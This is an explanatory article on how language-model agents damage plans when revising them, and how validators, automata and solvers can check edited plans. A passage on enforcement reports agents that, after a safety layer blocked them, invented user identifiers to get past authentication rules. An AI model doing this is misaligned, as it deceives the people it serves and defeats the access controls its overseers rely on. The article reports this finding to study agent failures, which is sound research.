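|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 81.67% |
| 1 | 409 | 85.21% |
| 2 | 424 | 88.33% |
| 3 | 436 | 90.83% |

Each round solved about a fifth of the remaining problems (17 of 88, then 15 of 71, then 12 of 56). The rate had not fallen by the third round, so a fourth might also have helped.

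The curve couldn't have gone down, because the loop stops editing a plan once it is valid. The curve therefore doesn't show how often a revision damaged a plan that still had other faults. A loop without a reliable validator may go on to revise a plan that was already correct and break it.

Changing only the faulty part worked better than rewriting the whole plan. After three rounds, targeted revision had gained 9.16 percentage points, compared with 6.66 for regenerating the plan and 7.29 for regenerating both the reasoning and the plan. Regeneration gained more in the first round but little afterwards. Targeted revision's lead over the better of the other two is fairly small, at 9 problems out of 480.

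The domains again have no budgets or deadlines, and none of the three kinds of critique describes an overrun. VAL can check numbers and durations if the problem states them. To handle overruns, the critique program would still need a fourth kind of message that lists the steps counting towards the exceeded limit. The revision model would also need training examples of overruns, since Liu and colleagues made theirs by damaging valid plans in the three ways that the critique can describe.

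### Accumulated damage and patch debt

When an agent repairs a plan many times, even rare mistakes add up. If each repair has a probability p of causing damage that nobody notices, and the repairs are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in n repairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each repair has a 2% risk of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 repairs is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A check that catches nine out of ten mistakes lowers the risk per repair to 0.2% and the overall risk to about 4%.

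Real repairs are unlikely to be independent. If some plans are fragile and others robust, the damage is concentrated in the fragile ones, so fewer plans are damaged. But each repair may use up spare time or money and make the next one riskier.

Tewari's penalty for earlier repairs rises with what he calls patch debt, the number of repairs since the agent last made a fresh plan. The agent incurs this penalty in each period, along with one for any mismatch between the plan and the world. It can continue with the plan, repair it, replan or stop. A repair removes the mismatch but adds 1 to the patch debt, while a new plan resets both to zero.

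One of his numerical examples shows why the debt eventually tips the balance. A new plan costs 3.2 to make and another 0.6 for the disruption to others, while a repair has a fixed cost of 0.35. Replanning therefore costs up to 3.45 more. But each repair adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period. If a cost one period ahead counts for 95% of a cost now, a permanent extra cost of 0.09 is equivalent to paying

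0.09 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.8

today. Two repairs that the agent never clears away thus add 3.6, slightly more than the price difference. This is only a rough comparison, because the agent will go on to repair the new plan too. In the policy that Tewari computed for this example, replanning replaces repair at some point within the first five repairs.

The debt doesn't have to grow with every repair, though. Tewari acknowledges that a repair can also simplify a plan and reduce it.

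In the same model, an agent should tolerate small mismatches because every revision also carries a penalty. This applies to plans that have become slightly inefficient, but not to plans that violate a hard constraint, because the model treats every mismatch as a penalty the agent may choose to accept.

An agent can also avoid adding one repair on top of another. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (2012) describes a method for this. When a repaired plan fails again, the agent discards the earlier repair and returns to the original plan, unless the new failure is in the steps that the repair added. It executes the rest of the original plan first and makes a repair only at the end. That order could be dangerous in the table move, because if the comparison failed and the agent carried on, only the new precondition of step 4 would stop it from deleting the old table.

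Going back to the original plan is still useful before anything has run. After edit A exceeds the limit, the agent can discard it and repair the original plan again, this time accounting for both requirements. The original plan has 9 spare read-only minutes, enough for the 2-minute snapshot in edit C, whereas keeping edit A would require cutting 6 minutes.

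## How edits by language-model agents go wrong

A language model can fix the fault someone points out and, in the same edit, break something that worked. It may drop an earlier requirement while handling a new one, push a total over its limit, delete a step that a later one depends on, or replace a correct plan with a wrong one. Researchers have recorded all of these errors. But most of their experiments compare average scores before and after revision, and an average can rise even when many revisions make the result worse.

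### Losing requirements over a conversation

Travel planning is a common test because travellers keep changing their minds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, wrote 153 conversations with 570 user messages, set in 40 Chinese cities. The agent plans a trip, and the traveller then adds or withdraws requests or reports a disruption such as bad weather. For each message t, the researchers keep a hidden list H of the hard constraints in force:

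Hₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ ∪ added) ∖ withdrawn

A requirement therefore stays on the list until the traveller changes or cancels it. The request fulfilment score measures whether the new itinerary does what the traveller asked for in the latest message, and the intent preservation score measures whether it still satisfies the requirements already in force.

Of the 18 models, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest intent preservation, at 0.77 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 and GPT-5.4-Mini 0.42. When the traveller's needs kept changing, Gemini's score fell to 0.71 by the fourth message. After disruptions such as bad weather, Gemini chose the right kind of response 90% of the time. It scored 0.77 on intent preservation in these cases but only 0.60 on request fulfilment, so it had more trouble adapting to the disruption than keeping the older requirements.

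Damage from edits accounts for only part of the shortfall. The lowest score, 0.10, belonged to a Qwen model that chose the wrong kind of response in two thirds of its turns, for example by asking a question when it should have planned. Its score therefore seems to reflect these mistakes as well as lost requirements. A requirement that the previous itinerary already missed would also lower the score.

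In other tests, the agent learns about a constraint only by breaking it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. In the main test, each task has an average of about 41 hidden constraints. Some concern the home (there is no iron) and others the user's preferences (no tools that produce high heat). Language-model judges check each plan, and their feedback covers only the constraints it broke, or only those concerning the home if it broke both kinds. The test ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, after 20 turns, or when the agent breaks no new constraint for two turns in a row, because it is then probably repeating old mistakes.

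Across ten models, agents broke constraints they already knew an average of 0.8 times per task, and 18% of tasks ended early. Other agents followed the constraints but produced plans that no longer served the task's purpose. Gemini-3.1-Pro ended with a plan that satisfied every constraint in 91% of tasks, but only 35% of its final plans also passed the judges' ratings for qualities such as effectiveness and physical plausibility. GPT-5 had the highest rate of plans that passed both tests, at 68%. The ratings generally fell as constraints accumulated. Part of that decline could be a selection effect, because tasks with an easy solution end early and the tasks that remain in later turns are harder.

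### Running totals

An agent can remember a budget and still overspend. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) compared how well two systems kept to a budget when planning five-day trips. In the first, one agent planned the days in sequence, with all its search results and notes in one growing context. In the second, each day had its own planner with a separate context. A coordinator divided the budget among the days, and a program added up the spending and rejected any choice that would exceed the total.

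| Day | Within budget, one agent in sequence | Within budget, separate planners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 42% | 91% |

Bui and colleagues call the decline "constraint drift". In their view, the model pays less attention to the budget as other text piles up after it. But if the figure for each day refers to all spending up to then, it would fall even for a model with perfect attention. Costs are never negative, so the running totals satisfy

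S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄ ≤ S₅

and a trip that is over budget on day 3 is still over budget on day 5. The share of trips within budget can only stay level or fall.

The separate planners did far better than the single agent, but they differed from it in several ways. When the researchers removed the coordinator, the share of trips that met every requirement fell by 13 percentage points, mainly because more trips broke the budget. The share fell by 9.6 points when they removed the program that tracks spending, and by 7.2 points when the days were planned one after another. Dividing the budget in advance and adding up the spending therefore account for much of the gain.

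These were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *Trip+*, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored at least 0.95 on budgets, though those budgets may have been easier to meet. It scored only 0.39 on comfort and pace, which also add up over the whole plan but had no numerical limit. 99% of its plans had problems such as crowded schedules, too little rest or tight connections. Each visit may be reasonable on its own even when the whole day is exhausting.

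### Revisions that break correct work

Sometimes an agent deletes a step because it looks unnecessary. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had collected early predictions about AI and had to average them. It correctly planned to call a tool that turns phrases such as "5-15 years" into numbers. After a critique suggested skipping this step for efficiency, the revised plan went straight to the calculation, using numbers that no tool had produced.

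In the table move, the comparison depends on edit C's snapshot, but a critic might likewise call the snapshot redundant because the new server already holds the same rows.

The example is a single case, but Sun and colleagues also measured how revision affected six open models. The models revised their work alone or with comments from a critic, and with or without a list of typical errors. When models working alone revised their choice of the next few steps, the share of correct answers fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 16.7 points. With a critic, it rose in 11 comparisons and stayed the same in one. Whole plans improved in 23 of 24 comparisons across both methods.

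Sun and colleagues suggest that choosing the next few steps needs less reflection, so more of it leads to overcorrection. Simple arithmetic could explain much of the difference. Let c be the share of answers that are correct before revision, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

change = (1 − c) · f − c · b

Suppose revision always fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 20% of correct ones. The largest InternVL model started with 22% of whole plans and 79% of next steps correct, so these rates predict a gain of 27 points for whole plans and a loss of 8 for next steps. When the model revised its own work with the list of errors, it gained 29 points on whole plans and lost 7 on next steps. It may have broken correct answers at the same rate in both settings, with a net loss only where most answers were already correct.

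A model can also abandon a correct plan before anyone sees it. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) monitored models that reason in writing before they answer. Whenever a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the monitor paused it and had it write out, on a separate branch, the plan its reasoning implied. The validator VAL checked this draft, then the monitor discarded the branch and the model continued from where it had stopped.

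The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, solved 414 of 500 problems. The published percentages imply that in 29 of the 86 failures, it had produced a valid draft before its invalid final plan. Stopping at the first valid draft raised the number solved to 443. Of those 29 failures, 27 came from one domain, in which an elevator carries passengers. Two of the other four domains had none, so this failure can be common on one kind of task and absent from another. PIVOT's travel plans had a similar problem, with wrong values in the final itinerary even though the search results contained the correct ones.

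When a draft had an error such as an unmet precondition, these models changed its existing steps by the next check in only 32–37% of cases. In the rest, they kept the faulty steps and sometimes added more after them.

### Plans that work but are dangerous

A plan can satisfy every precondition and reach its goal while hurting someone. *DESPITE*, a benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks, includes one, based on a real injury report, in which a robot has to throw away a knife left on a kitchen counter. The shortest plan has four actions: go to the counter, grasp the blade, go to the bin and drop the knife. The safe plan has five because the robot detects the handle before grasping it. The prompt doesn't state the danger, so the model has to infer it. An editor who only wants a shorter plan would prefer the dangerous four-action one.

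Such plans are common on difficult tasks. In a sample of 100, 30% of Kimi-K2's plans worked but were dangerous, only 25% were safe, and the rest couldn't run or didn't reach the goal. Irrelevant options make plans less safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), the main paper on the benchmark, added 2 to 64 unnecessary actions to the choices in 50 tasks. Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's plans still worked, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 percentage points.

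Language models find it easier to recognise a dangerous action than to avoid danger throughout a plan. In *CAPSafe* (2026), several models identified over 91% of unsafe actions when they judged actions individually. When models planned whole tasks, the best system, Gemini-3-pro with a round of reflection, completed only 78% of them successfully and safely. Reflection made plans less hazardous but often lowered the share that completed the task, which suggests some safety edits removed parts of the plan that the task needed.

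Repeated attempts help on average. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested agents on 150 household tasks with safety goals, such as leaving the toaster switched off. On one set of 50 tasks, GPT-4.1-Mini's success rate rose from 60% to 84% and its safety rate from 60% to 78% after three rounds of replanning with a critic.

Between the first and second rounds with the critic, the share of tasks in which Qwen3-32B achieved every goal rose from 60% to 66%, but the share of individual goals it achieved fell from 75.1% to 72.8%. It must therefore have achieved fewer goals in the remaining tasks. The revisions may have broken parts of the plans that had worked, or the results may have varied by chance between runs.

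None of these benchmarks measures the damage that a repair causes. *DESPITE* scores plans that a model writes from scratch, while *CAPSafe* and Sadhu and colleagues compare overall rates with and without revision.

### Counting what a repair breaks

To measure the damage directly, researchers have to check a plan against the same requirements before and after its repair. Liu and colleagues came close to this with *AdaPlanBench*. They took plans that satisfied every constraint but that the judges had rated poorly in some respect, and told the model what to improve. With up to six more revisions, accuracy rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones.

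These figures show that improving one quality of a plan can break many of its constraints, but they don't establish that the models forgot those constraints. With about 41 constraints per task, the agent may never have been told many of them. If it replaces a weak tool with a better one that the user turns out to dislike, the plan becomes invalid even though the agent didn't ignore anything it had been told. Counting violations of known and unknown constraints separately would distinguish these cases.

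*Safe by Accident* (2026) gives a more direct count for code. Models repaired 265 programs that didn't meet a crash-safety requirement, using the requirement and a report that the program had failed testing. Models accessed through an API fixed 85–98% of the programs on the first attempt, and 0–7% of their repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original program didn't have. For models run locally, 13–34% of repairs did. These rates may be too low because they leave out new failures of a kind the program already had.

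### What might cause the damage

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the same result often fits more than one.

**The feedback mentions only the broken rule.** When Liu and colleagues added a list of every known constraint to the prompt at each turn, the share of plans that satisfied every constraint typically rose by 5–15%, so incomplete feedback probably explains part of the problem. The travel planner also lost commonsense requirements when its feedback covered only the budget, which supports this explanation. But the list also put old rules next to the latest message, and their position may have mattered more than the list's completeness. To separate the two effects, researchers could supply the full list in every run, placing it at the start of the prompt in some runs and at the end in others.

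**The other rules may be too far back in the context.** Gemini's decline by the fourth message in *Trip+* fits this explanation, as does the overspending on later days in *HiMAP-Travel*. But by the fourth message there are usually also more requirements to satisfy at once, and spending accumulates, so a plan is more likely to exceed its budget on later days whatever the context length. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* shows that irrelevant actions can reduce safety, but its prompts contained no rule about danger that the model could have overlooked. A better test would keep the plan and its requirements fixed and add irrelevant text between the requirements and the request for an edit. For budgets, another test would show the agent the current total before each choice without shortening the context. If the overspending stopped, the cause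 was difficulty keeping track of the total rather than the length of the context.

**The model doesn't work out what happens later in the plan.** This would explain the missing conversion step in Sun and colleagues' example and the faulty drafts that models left unchanged. It also fits the finding that the constraint list raised accuracy by less than 3% for three of the four models. The models had the rules but still couldn't build a good plan around them. The gap in *CAPSafe* between judging single actions and planning whole tasks is weaker evidence, because a model that catches 91% of unsafe actions, and has to avoid three of them in one task, will succeed only about 75% of the time (0.91³), even if it reasons no worse about long plans. Researchers could test this explanation by having a program show the model the state after every later step of its edited plan, without saying which rule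 fails. If the model then corrected its edits, it had probably been unable to work out those states itself.

**Training may reward the visible fix.** Liu and colleagues suspect that models focus on the newest criticism and neglect older requirements. Rewarding a model for resolving the latest complaint could cause this, but so could a habit of giving more weight to recent text. Gemini's results after disruptions in *Trip+* don't fit a simple version of Liu and colleagues' idea, because Gemini met the new demands less reliably than the old ones. None of these studies compares different rewards for repair. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same repairs, rewarding one for resolving the complaint and the other for the validity of the whole plan, and then test both with identical prompts.

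The evidence is strongest for two causes of bad edits, incomplete feedback and the model's failure to work out an edit's later effects. Showing the model all the rules helps, but many plans still fail to achieve their goals.

### How far stronger models have improved

Stronger models make these mistakes less often. The proprietary models in *AdaPlanBench* lost about half as many valid plans during revision as the open models did, and the API models in *Safe by Accident* rarely introduced a new kind of failure.

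A model's size and reputation are poor predictors of how well it edits, though. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 for intent preservation in *Trip+*, well above GPT-5.4. In *Safe by Accident*, a Gemma 4 model that uses 4 billion parameters at a time repaired 97% of the faulty programs, while a Qwen coding model that uses 3 billion repaired 29%.

Many of the failure rates are probably too high for current models. Bui and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested small models, the models in *VESTABENCH* date from 2025, and even the newest models in *Trip+* came out in the first half of 2026. Stronger models can still fail in these ways, particularly when nobody tells them which requirement their last edit broke.

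### Signs of a damaging edit

An edited plan can look complete when read alone, so a reviewer needs to compare it with the old plan and the full list of requirements. The table lists warning signs, with examples from the table move.

| Failure | Sign in the edited plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost requirement | Nothing in the plan meets a request from an earlier message | The agent adds a notice to customers but no longer deletes the old table |
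| Overrun | The plan gives no total, or its total doesn't match the sum of the steps | The plan promises 36 read-only minutes, but the steps add up to 51 |
| Missing step | A later step uses a result that no step produces | The agent compares the old table with a snapshot it never took |
| Abandoned valid plan | An earlier draft passes a check that the final plan fails | The agent drafts edit C but submits edit A |
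| Returning fault | A problem from an earlier round is back | The agent removes the comparison to shorten the read-only period |
| New conflict | The edit brings in a tool or resource that nobody has checked | The snapshot doesn't fit on the new server's disk |
| New hazard | The plan is shorter because a safety check is gone, or it leaves something switched on or open | The job ends with the service still read-only |

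## Checking the whole plan after the edit

A program can find most of these faults before the agent carries out any step, by running the edited plan through a model of the world. This takes far less computation than planning. For a plan with n steps and c plan-wide constraints, the program tests each step's preconditions and makes roughly n · c further tests. Fox and Long (2003) point out in *PDDL2.1* that a plan is finite, so a program can check it simply by simulating it.

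### Running edit A through the model

The full check works as follows:

1. Begin in the state from which the agent will start. If part of the plan has already run, include the minutes, money and space it has used.
2. Before each step, test its preconditions.
3. Apply the step's effects and update every running total.
4. Test the invariants, limits and ordering rules in the new state. (The invariants must also hold in the first state.)
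5. After the last step, test the goal and anything else that had to happen by the end.
6. Return each violated rule together with the run that violates it.

Edit A puts the comparison directly before the deletion. The check gives these results:

| Step | Preconditions | Read-only minutes so far | Total minutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to read-only | true | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | true | 30 | 31 |
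| Switch traffic | true | 33 | 34 |
| Compare | true | 48 | 49 |
| Delete the old table | true | 50 | 51 |
| Allow writes | true | 51 | 52 |

Every step can run, customers can read the table throughout, and the job ends in time with the old table gone. Only the sum of the read-only minutes fails. A useful report to the agent would look like this:

```
Violated:   read-only for at most 45 minutes
Exceeded:   during the comparison (33 -> 48)
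Final sum:  51, which is 6 too many
Counted:    copy 30, switch 3, compare 15, delete 2, allow writes 1
Still met:  all other requirements; 8 minutes to spare in the whole job
```

The program should continue to the end after it finds an overrun. If it stopped at the comparison, it would report an overrun of only 3 minutes, and an agent that saved exactly 3 minutes would fail the next check.

### Validators, automata and solvers

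VAL, the validator used in several of the studies above, runs this kind of check on plans written in PDDL. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) call a plan executable if its preconditions and invariants hold whenever they have to, and valid if it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. The program splits a step that takes time into a start and an end, and tests the step's invariants after every other event in between. It checked several thousand plans at an international planning competition.

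Some conditions fail only in the middle of a step. One example from Howey and colleagues is the condition

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0

for times t between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. For conditions like this, VAL has to work out where the expression crosses zero. Howey and colleagues needed such calculations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge could drop below its minimum while several activities drew power at once. In the table move, copying might create large temporary files and delete them before it finishes. A checker that knows only the disk space before and after copying would not notice if the disk filled up in between.

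A smaller problem is that computers round numbers, so a validator has to accept values within some tolerance of a limit. A company that can't accept even a slight overrun should set its limit a little lower.

VAL can also give advice on a failed plan. If a factory machine with a long list of preconditions can't start because nobody has switched it on, VAL reports that one condition instead of the whole list. For a numerical limit, it reports the current values. If only one action could supply a missing condition, Howey and colleagues have the program make the repair. Otherwise, they leave the choice to a person. In the table move, only the comparison can establish that the tables match, so this method could produce edit A. The advice doesn't cover the side effects of a new step, so the check has to run again after each repair.

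An automaton is more useful when a plan leaves the order of some steps open. The automaton for "compare before deleting" has three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "satisfied" if a successful comparison comes first, or to "violated" if the deletion does. Ten independent steps can run in 3,628,800 orders, and testing one order would prove little about the others. But the checker only needs to track which steps have finished and which state the automaton is in, so it has at most 2¹⁰ · 3 = 3,072 combinations to examine.

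Automata can also count, but they need a separate state for each value. In whole minutes, the 45-minute limit needs 47 states (0 to 45, and one for an overrun) and the 60-minute limit needs 62. Tracking both together needs up to 2,914 states, whereas a validator stores two numbers.

Constraint solvers such as Z3, from Microsoft Research, determine whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. Suppose copying could take anywhere from 25 to 40 minutes. To test edit C, which adds a 2-minute snapshot and compares the tables after allowing writes, the agent asks for a copying time c that breaks the read-only limit:

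25 ≤ c ≤ 40 and c + 2 + 3 + 1 > 45

Any copying time above 39 minutes is an answer, so edit C can fail. If copying never took more than 39 minutes, Z3 would report that no answer exists, which would prove that edit C meets the limit for every copying time in the range. On some problems, such as those that multiply unknown whole numbers, Z3 may run out of time or return "unknown". The agent should treat either outcome as a failed check.

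| Tool | What it can decide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Whether one plan, run as written, meets every stated requirement | Durations and outcomes are fixed |
| Automaton search | Whether any permitted order of the steps breaks a rule | Numbers require many states |
| Constraint solver | Whether any values in a given range break a rule | It may not reach an answer |

### A factory plan returned with its violating run

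*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, April 2026) used automata to check plans for robots that share an assembly station. GPT-5 divided the work among the robots and specified which tasks had to wait for others. The combined plan can be unsafe even if each robot is able to do all its own tasks, so a central program checked the combined plan before anything moved.

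Each safety rule either required two events to happen in a set order or forbade them from happening at the same time. A language model translated each rule into temporal logic, a human expert checked the translation, and a program turned it into an automaton. The central program then searched every state that the robots and the automaton could reach together.

One rule required a robot to move a pin before another part, a small gear, was moved. The search found a run in which the gear moved first. GPT-5 then received the unsafe plan, the violated rule and the run, along with the available robots, actions and locations. It had to return a revised plan with a reason for each change, and it had up to five attempts. The researchers ran each of three scenarios 20 times:

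| Robots, parts, rules | Rules met by GPT-5 alone | Rules met with the checker | Average repair attempts | Checking time | States explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 s | 170 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1.53 s | 1,378 |
| 4, 6, 4 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 25.46 s | 14,618 |

The percentages are shares of rules satisfied, so they don't show how many plans were safe. In the largest scenario, 20 plans with four rules each make 80 rules, of which 69 (86.25%) were satisfied. The 11 violations could be spread over as few as 3 plans or as many as 11, so between 15% and 55% of the final plans were still unsafe. The checker can identify those plans, and the factory can refuse to run them.

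The study doesn't show how much the violating run itself helped. GPT-5 alone had no repair loop, so some of the improvement may have come from more attempts. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the model the same number of attempts and tell it only that the plan had failed.

### When checking only the changed part is enough

Checking time can grow quickly, as it did for Lim and colleagues, so it would help to recheck only what an edit could have affected. Database researchers have studied this since around 1980, because testing every record after every update would be slow. Martinenghi (2024), in *Simplified integrity checking for an expressive class of denial constraints*, gives the example of a list of books in which no ISBN may have two titles. Someone adds a book with ISBN i and title t. Any violation would involve a pair of entries, and there are four cases:

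- **Two old entries:** The list was consistent before the update, so they can't conflict.
- **An old entry and the new one:** They conflict if the old entry has ISBN i and a different title.
- **The new entry and an old one:** This is the same test with the order reversed.
- **The new entry and itself:** It has only one title, so it can't conflict.

The database therefore needs to look up only the entries with ISBN i. Martinenghi's method derives such reduced tests automatically for a broad class of constraints. In his notation, D is the database, Dᵁ the database after the update, Γ the full set of constraints and Γᵁ the reduced test. For every D that satisfies Γ,

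Dᵁ satisfies Γ exactly when D satisfies Γᵁ.

The reduced test uses only the old state, so the program can run it before making the update. *Don't go gaga with GIGO* (2024) contrasts this with testing after the update, when a failed test may mean undoing the change. An agent can undo an edit to a plan that hasn't started, but it can't bring back a deleted table, so it needs to run the test before any irreversible step.

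The condition that D already satisfies Γ is a problem for plan repair, which starts with a faulty plan. If the agent replaces the copying tool in the original table move, a reduced test can show that the replacement causes no new violation, but the plan will still delete the old table without comparing it with the copy. An agent can safely use reduced tests only for the constraints that the old plan met, and has to check the violated ones in full.

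#### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 to reason about programs that change memory, has a general rule for leaving something out of a check. It is called the frame rule:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The first part means that if P holds before program C runs, Q holds afterwards. The symbol ∗ means that two conditions concern separate parts of memory. If C needs only the part described by P, then R, which describes a separate part, is still true afterwards. (C also must not change any variable that R mentions.)

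For a plan, R would cover everything that the unchanged steps and remaining constraints depend on. After replacing one stretch of a plan, the agent can skip the rest of the check if the new stretch breaks no rule and leaves every fact and number that matters later as the old stretch left it. The later steps then run exactly as they did in the previous check. This assumes that check covered them and found no violation.

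Time rarely meets this condition, because nearly every step changes the clock. For a limit, though, the numbers need not stay the same. The checker can carry a summary with three numbers: the minutes used before the change (b), the minutes in the changed part (e) and the minutes the unchanged rest will need (r). The plan meets the read-only limit if

b + e + r ≤ 45

Databases use similar summaries. Bernstein, Blaustein and Clarke showed in *Fast Maintenance of Integrity Assertions Using Redundant Aggregate Data* that storing the minimum and maximum of certain sets is enough to enforce a large class of constraints. For example, if no order may exceed a credit limit, a database that stores the largest order amount can check a new limit against that one number.

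#### A sound partial check and an unsound one

Suppose the company approves edit C after a full check, and the agent then replaces its copying tool with one that takes 28 minutes instead of 30. The new tool makes the same complete copy, keeps the old table readable and uses no more disk space at any point. Every later fact stays the same and both time totals fall by 2 minutes, so the agent only has to check the new copying step.

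This works because both time constraints are upper limits. If the company also allowed deletions only after 6 p.m., finishing 2 minutes earlier could make the plan invalid. The agent would then have to recheck the time of the deletion.

Checking only the changed part of edit A gives the wrong answer. The preconditions of the comparison and the deletion that follows it are true, and after the deletion, every true-or-false fact that later steps need is the same as before. But the comparison adds 15 minutes to a total that the read-only limit depends on. A partial check that used the summary would find the problem, because the total would be 33 + 15 + 3 = 51 minutes.

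The summary can go out of date when an edit changes which steps count towards the read-only limit, so the agent has to recompute r after any such edit. If the edit allows writes earlier, some later steps no longer count, and the old r is too high. If the edit delays writes, the old r may be too low.

### Learned checkers and language models as judges

Many agents have no formal model of their tools, so researchers also train programs to recognise faulty plans. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show their order and dependencies. A graph neural network, which updates each node's representation with information from its neighbours, scores the whole plan and estimates the risk of an error at each step and link. If the score is low, a language model may replace a risky step or insert a step on a risky link. The agent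 keeps the new plan only if its score is higher.

To get training examples, the researchers damaged correct plans by replacing a tool with a similar one, deleting steps or merging several into one. They kept the damaged plans executable so the checker couldn't rely on obvious mismatches between one tool's output and the next tool's input.

The comparison used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and allowed one round of revision. Accuracy here is the share of plans whose steps and links exactly match a reference plan:

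| Check used for the revision | AI workflows | Multimedia | Everyday services | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| None, the model just revises its plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Language-model reviewer | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Rules for which tools can connect | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

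On everyday services, revision without a separate check barely changed the score for the choice of tools, from 97.1 to 96.9, but the score for the links between tools fell from 84.2 to 60.1. The model still had the right steps but connected them differently from the reference plan. Some of these connections may have been acceptable, because the measure counts every departure from the reference as an error.

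Feedback from a checker that ignores how steps fit together can be worse than no feedback. Hao and colleagues tested a version of their checker that assessed steps and links without passing information between neighbours. With the strongest of their three planners, revising plans using this version lowered accuracy on AI workflows from 41.2% to 33.0%, while using the full checker raised it to 43.8%.

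The rule-based check in this comparison is exact, but it only tests whether one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input. GNNVerifier checks for a wider range of faults and can be wrong about any of them. Its inputs contain no durations or limits, so it cannot detect the overrun in edit A.

Language models can judge requirements that nobody has formalised, such as whether a travel plan is too tiring. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* includes a study of household plans in which model judges reached up to 90% recall (the share of real faults found) and up to 100% precision (the share of reported faults that were real). The survey rates that study at high risk of bias. Rosa and colleagues' critic was much less reliable on formal problem files. A model judge is useful for suggesting problems, but a program that adds up the minutes should decide whether a plan meets the read-only limit.

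### What agents do when a check fails

The survey covers 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. The enforcement systems in these studies mostly block an unsafe action, log it or abort the task, and none repairs the plan.

Blocking a step can cause the violation it was meant to prevent. Suppose a monitor checks each step of edit A just before that step runs. It blocks the comparison when the service has been read-only for 33 minutes, and the agent aborts. The service stays read-only, so it exceeds the limit 12 minutes later unless someone intervenes. Checking the whole plan before running the first step would have avoided this.

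In one study from the survey, a safety layer intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open models in simulated customer service, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication rules. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study in one narrow domain.

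Agent-C is the exception among the enforcement systems. It uses a solver to restrict the text a model can generate, so the model produces only tool calls the rules allow. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces one call at a time, and a permitted call can still make the plan impossible to finish. At the point where edit A would start the comparison, the rules let the agent either take a snapshot or allow writes. If it takes the snapshot first, it can still finish as in edit C, but if it allows writes first, customers can change the copy, the comparison can no longer run, and the agent can never safely delete the old table.

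Some systems come closer to repair than the survey's summary suggests. The survey lists the factory study under verification rather than enforcement, although GPT-5 revised the unsafe plans in that study. GAVEL, which inserts missing steps into household plans, also checks the whole plan again after each edit. Neither is guaranteed to find a valid plan. The survey is also incomplete. When the researchers repeated their search, they found ten relevant studies they had missed.

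### What a passed check leaves unproved

A validator can't test a requirement that nobody gave it. Edit C, for instance, passes every test even though it ends the old table's use as a fallback too early. Mistranslating a requirement is as dangerous as omitting it. On one benchmark cited in the survey, 96.1% of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote had correct syntax, but only 24.8% described the intended task. Newer models probably do better, but a validator would still accept a plan that solves the wrong problem.

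It helps to keep the checker's model separate from the one the agent used for planning. Huang and colleagues ran VAL on correct problem files prepared in advance, not on the files the language models had written, so a plan based on a faulty description could still fail the check. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write and review the correct files.

Software can expose some errors in a description. The agent in *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses VAL and a planner to find syntax errors, then has the planner look for a plan. If the planner fails, the agent can learn how many actions the planner discarded because their preconditions could never be true. If the planner only ran out of time or memory, the agent receives that reason instead. The agent can therefore distinguish a probable mistake in the description from a search that needed more time or memory. However, a planner may also find a plan for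 an incorrect description.

The world can also differ from a correctly written model. In the table move, the model lists a match between the tables as an effect of the comparison, so the check covers only the case where the copy is good. The agent should run a second check for the case where the comparison finds missing rows. Under edit A, it would have used 48 read-only minutes by then and would need another 30 to copy the table again.

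Durations are estimates too, so the agent should replace them with measured times as it works and repeat the check before each step that it can't undo. It also needs a timer during long steps. After copying, edit C needs 6 more read-only minutes for the snapshot, the switch and allowing writes, so copying can take up to 39 minutes. If copying is still running after 39 minutes, edit C can no longer meet the limit, and the agent should discard the copy and allow writes to the old table, which takes 1 minute.

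## What software repair shows about fixes that break working behaviour

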